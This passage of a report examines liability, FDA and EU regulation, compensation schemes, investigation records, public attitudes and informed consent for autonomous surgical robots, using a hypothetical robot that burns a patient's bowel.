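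Warnings could still protect the manufacturer if a surgeon or hospital ignores them. The Washington Supreme Court allowed the jury to consider whether the surgeon's disregard of the warnings was a superseding cause, a later wrong that relieves the manufacturer of liability. A robot's maker could list patients the robot must not treat, such as anyone with earlier abdominal surgery, and blame a hospital that ignored the list. But about a third of the mostly healthy women in the SALSTER trial had already had abdominal surgery, so a list strict enough to protect the maker could exclude many routine patients.

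### American permission to sell and to practise

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a surgical robot for a stated use. It treats the robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed as moderate-risk devices, and has cleared most of them as substantially equivalent to older devices. A new kind of moderate-risk device can go through the De Novo route, in which the FDA assesses its risks directly. Later devices can claim equivalence to it. Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which many small changes, each cleared as equivalent to the last, add up to a very different machine. A company could in theory move towards an unsupervised robot this way without any version facing the strictest review.

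Premarket approval is a review for high-risk devices that normally requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Khanna and colleagues suggest classifying robots with higher autonomy as high-risk. Lee and colleagues see the advantages but note that the time and cost of approval could keep smaller companies out of the market.

Stricter review could also make it harder for an injured patient to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state claims that a device with premarket approval had an unsafe design or inadequate warnings. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had generally left such claims open for devices cleared as equivalent to older ones. Patients can still sue over a device with premarket approval if the company broke the FDA's requirements. If the robot that burned the bowel had premarket approval and met every FDA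 requirement, the patient might be able to sue only the hospital and its doctors. A legislature that wanted both strict testing and compensation would have to provide the compensation separately.

The states license people to practise medicine, so FDA permission would not make the robot a surgeon. Federal rules also define a prescription device as one that is unsafe except under the supervision of a licensed practitioner. Lee and colleagues report a concern that robots at levels 4 and 5 might count as practising medicine because they make medical decisions. They leave the regulation of practice mainly to medical societies, but the states hold the legal power. Each state would have to decide whether a robot operating alone breaks its ban on unlicensed practice, or whether the doctor who ordered the operation is practising medicine with a tool.

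The FDA has not settled its approach to autonomous surgical robots. Its September 2026 draft guidance on surgical robots is not binding, and in December the agency was still seeking advice on how to evaluate autonomous functions. Guidance it finalised earlier lets makers of AI-enabled devices get permission in advance for specified software changes, so an injured patient would have to find out which version the robot was running during the operation.

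### European rules on oversight and defective products

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The amount of oversight required depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Article 14 does not require a surgeon in the room, and a remote surgeon might satisfy it, but a robot probably could not comply if nobody could intervene. A stop button might not be enough, because the robot has to stop in a way that is safe for the patient.

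The Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess the device, as it would for a robot that cuts tissue. This rule applies separately from the Act's list of high-risk uses. *On Healthcare Robots* criticized the draft list in 2021 for leaving out medicine.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to stop applying these duties directly to medical devices and to regulate their AI through device law. If that proposal becomes law, Article 14 may never apply directly to a surgical robot.

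The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and helps patients in several ways:

- Software counts as a product, so a faulty policy can be a defect.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or its causal role once the patient shows that it is likely.
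- The manufacturer can be liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates, or from continued learning, under its control.

The patient with the burned bowel would therefore not have to explain why a neural network had misread the tissue. The manufacturer could still argue that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has removed that defence.

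Member states have to write the directive into national law by the same date, 9 December 2026. If a country is late, a patient generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, although courts have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. The directive covers only defective products, so a patient who blamed the hospital for running the robot without a surgeon would have to rely on national negligence law. The Commission proposed another directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

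### Whether autonomous machines leave nobody responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee its behaviour. The makers of a learning machine cannot fully predict what it will do, and its users cannot control each action. The machine cannot deserve blame either, so when it causes harm, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed.

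This argument is weakest on what people must foresee to be responsible. A hospital cannot predict which loop of bowel the robot will burn, but it can predict that some patients will be injured with nobody there to respond. The hospital is responsible for choosing to operate under those conditions, and the manufacturer is responsible for offering the robot for such use. This reply is less convincing when the developers tested thoroughly, the hospital followed every instruction and the robot was safer than the available surgeons. In that case, there may be nobody to blame, but the patient still needs money for care.

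*Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (Jamjoom et al., 2022) reports a 2020 survey of 2,191 people in 78 countries. Respondents read five stories about a patient harmed in robotic surgery and chose who was most responsible.

| What happened | Party blamed most often | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon steering a robot remotely cut a large blood vessel | Surgeon | 67.6% |
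| A robotic telescope gave the surgeon the wrong position for a vessel | Manufacturer | 69.6% |
| A robot misplaced a spinal screw although the surgeon had programmed it correctly | Manufacturer | 63.4% |
| A robot replaced a hip as planned under supervision, but the pain got worse | Surgeon | 45.6% |
| A robot could not manage a complication in a cancer operation it had devised | Manufacturer | 36.7% |

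In the cancer story, 33.4% blamed the surgeon and 23.3% the hospital. Jamjoom and colleagues conclude that people blame surgeons even when the surgeons made no decisions, and cite Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine's failure. But the surgeon in the cancer story had decided to refer the patient to the robot. The stories also differed in the operation, the injury and what went wrong, so the changes in blame may not be due to autonomy alone. The researchers recruited many respondents through their own social networks and paid others a dollar through a website for online tasks.

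The law can compensate a patient without proof that anyone was at fault. Legislators could extend strict liability so that the manufacturer or hospital paid for every injury the robot caused, even if the robot had no defect. This would give the company that controls the design a reason to reduce injuries, but it could also keep a useful robot off the market. The patient would still have to show that the robot, not the disease, caused the injury, which can be difficult if the appendix had already burst before surgery.

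Another option is compulsory insurance. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer of a self-driving car to compensate victims first, and then lets it seek repayment from the manufacturer. A similar law for robots would spare patients a long dispute between hospital and manufacturer. If one patient in 769 received $700,000, the amount of the American settlement over a torn liver, compensation would cost about $910 per operation before administrative costs. Many payments would be smaller. The greater difficulty is setting the premium, because insurers need an injury rate and nobody knows the rate for a robot working alone.

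No-fault schemes go furthest, because patients do not have to prove negligence. New Zealand compensates people for injuries caused by treatment and largely bars them from suing for compensation. Sweden's patient insurance covers injuries that better care could have avoided. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* supports this approach for injuries involving AI. Such schemes compensate more patients, often with smaller awards, but weaken the financial pressure on manufacturers to prevent injuries unless premiums rise with injuries. Regulators would still have to find out why a robot failed in order to protect future patients.

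Some lawyers have suggested making the robot itself a legal person. This would help injured patients only if somebody gave the robot money or insurance, and insurance could compensate them without making the robot a legal person.

### What an investigation would need

To find out why the robot burned the bowel, investigators would need more than an ordinary surgical video:

- the original images from every camera, at the quality the policy received
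- the commanded and actual positions of the instruments, the forces on them and the timing of the electric current
- the policy's outputs, any alarms and the state of each safety check
- the exact software version and settings, including the random numbers if the policy uses them
- sound and video from the room, with a record of every keypress and takeover
- the maintenance history and number of uses of each instrument

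All these records need a common clock, because a sensor delay like the one in the rabbit experiment could make the current appear to have started before the jaws closed. Engineers need the random numbers because a diffusion policy can compute different movements from the same image. With the complete record, they could run the same software on the same images and check whether it produced the same movement.

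The law may allow records of robotic operations to be deleted too soon. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but the logs need only be kept for six months. This is long enough for most bowel injuries, which appear within days. But a woman who becomes pregnant eight years after a robot closed her fallopian tubes would need video of the operation to show whether the robot had clipped the wrong structure. Hospitals should therefore keep records of tubal sterilisation for at least ten years. An independent body should hold a copy, since the hospital and manufacturer would both have an interest in what it showed.

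### How willing people are

Patients may refuse an unsupervised robot even if the law compensates them for harm. In *Surveying public attitudes towards the use of surgery robots in Europe* (Jain and Fosch-Villaronga, 2022), 63% of 750 Europeans said they were comfortable with fully autonomous robots replacing traditional surgery. The figure rose to 88% when the question included medical supervision.

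The 63% overstates enthusiasm for a robot working alone. It includes 196 people who were only slightly comfortable, and without them the figure is 37%. The question also covered both supervised operations and those with no surgeon involved. More than half of the sample was aged 16 to 25, an age at which few people have had major surgery. The rise to 88% is more informative, because the same people answered both questions.

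Of the same respondents, 67% wanted doctors and hospitals to stay liable for harm as they are today, and 89% wanted manufacturers to be liable for technical faults. Respondents were generally uncomfortable with giving robots legal personality.

Shen, Xie and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,221 American adults in October 2020 for *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery*. Respondents read definitions of three kinds of robot and rated their agreement with statements about each. They viewed autonomous robots, which work "without direct interaction with the surgeon", less favourably than the other two. Shen and colleagues conclude that concerns about safety and reliability drive these attitudes, but the evidence for this is poor because answers to the questions meant to measure each concern were barely consistent with one another. The consistency scores were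 0.22 for safety and 0.26 for reliability, while researchers usually want at least 0.7.

Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023) reports a better-known American survey. According to Becker's ASC, 59% of the 11,004 adults surveyed would not want AI-driven robots used in their own surgery and 40% would. Men were more willing than women, at 47% and 33%. IT-Online reports that Pew asked about robots that can perform parts of surgery, and that most respondents still regarded them as a medical advance. More people might well have refused if asked about a whole operation with no surgeon.

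The most detailed answers come from interviews with 50 surgical patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in 2025. In *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, 56% were quite or extremely willing to have an operation with a semi-autonomous robot. Only 43% were as willing if the robot controlled the instruments, and 14% if it made decisions that could leave them disabled. Patients were more willing to accept a robot for operations they considered low-risk, and some gave appendectomy as an example. Some also said robots could help people who live far from a surgeon, but every patient wanted a surgeon in the room.

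These figures may be too favourable, because the interviewers began by describing some benefits of the robots and few of the patients they contacted took part. The percentages from different surveys are also not comparable, because "semi-autonomous" means different things in them. The Vanderbilt patients heard about robots that could act without direct control, whereas Shen and colleagues used the word for robots that only guide the surgeon.

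There is much less evidence about surgeons. *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?* surveyed surgeons in 2026 about their confidence in clinically validated AI tools, but those tools assist a surgeon who is still operating. A surgeon could welcome software that points out a nerve and still refuse to let a robot operate unsupervised.

None of these surveys is evidence that a robot is safe. *Public Perceptions and Determinants of Preference for Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, a study in the United Arab Emirates, found that believing robotic surgery to be safe was the only factor independently linked to preferring it. Such beliefs can be badly informed. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 21% of 747 people thought that surgeon-controlled robots operated autonomously. Public confidence could rise after an advertising campaign while the injury rate stayed the same,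 or collapse after one publicised death even if the robot was safer than surgeons.

### What patients should know before they agree

Consent is valid only if the patient understands what will happen and is free to refuse. Some American states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, while others require what a reasonable doctor would disclose. The difference could matter for robots, because the Vanderbilt researchers cite a survey in which 383 patients who had had surgery were more likely than surgeons to consider every type of information about robotic surgery essential.

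The Vanderbilt patients chose what they wanted to know from a list of 18 topics. Nearly all (98%) chose how the robot would be used, and 88% chose the risk of unexpected complications. Fewer chose evidence that the robot works (78%), its level of autonomy (74%), how the surgeon would deal with a system failure (74%), the alternatives (74%), and how often the robot had done the operation (70%).

If an unsupervised robot's system failed, no surgeon would be present to fix it. Patients should be told this, not just that the robot is "autonomous". They should also hear who would respond, how long a surgeon would take to arrive and what the staff could do until then. Khanna and colleagues likewise say that patients need accurate information about a robot's capabilities, its risks and the degree of human involvement.

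Doctors would also have to tell patients how little experience there was with the robot. If it had done 100 supervised operations without a serious injury, they should explain that the true rate of serious injury could still be as high as 3%, and that a surgeon had been ready to step in each time. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in the Robodoc case that doctors using a new method must tell patients it may carry risks that are still unknown.

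Agreeing to a known risk does not normally stop a patient from suing over negligence or a defective product. A signed consent form also does not show that the patient had a real choice. Someone whose only alternative is no operation may accept any robot on offer, so a regulator should not treat that acceptance as approval of the robot's safety. A woman considering tubal sterilisation usually has time to compare the robot with a surgeon or another form of contraception. She should also be told that ten-year pregnancy rates are available for sterilisations done by surgeons, but not for any done by a robot working alone.
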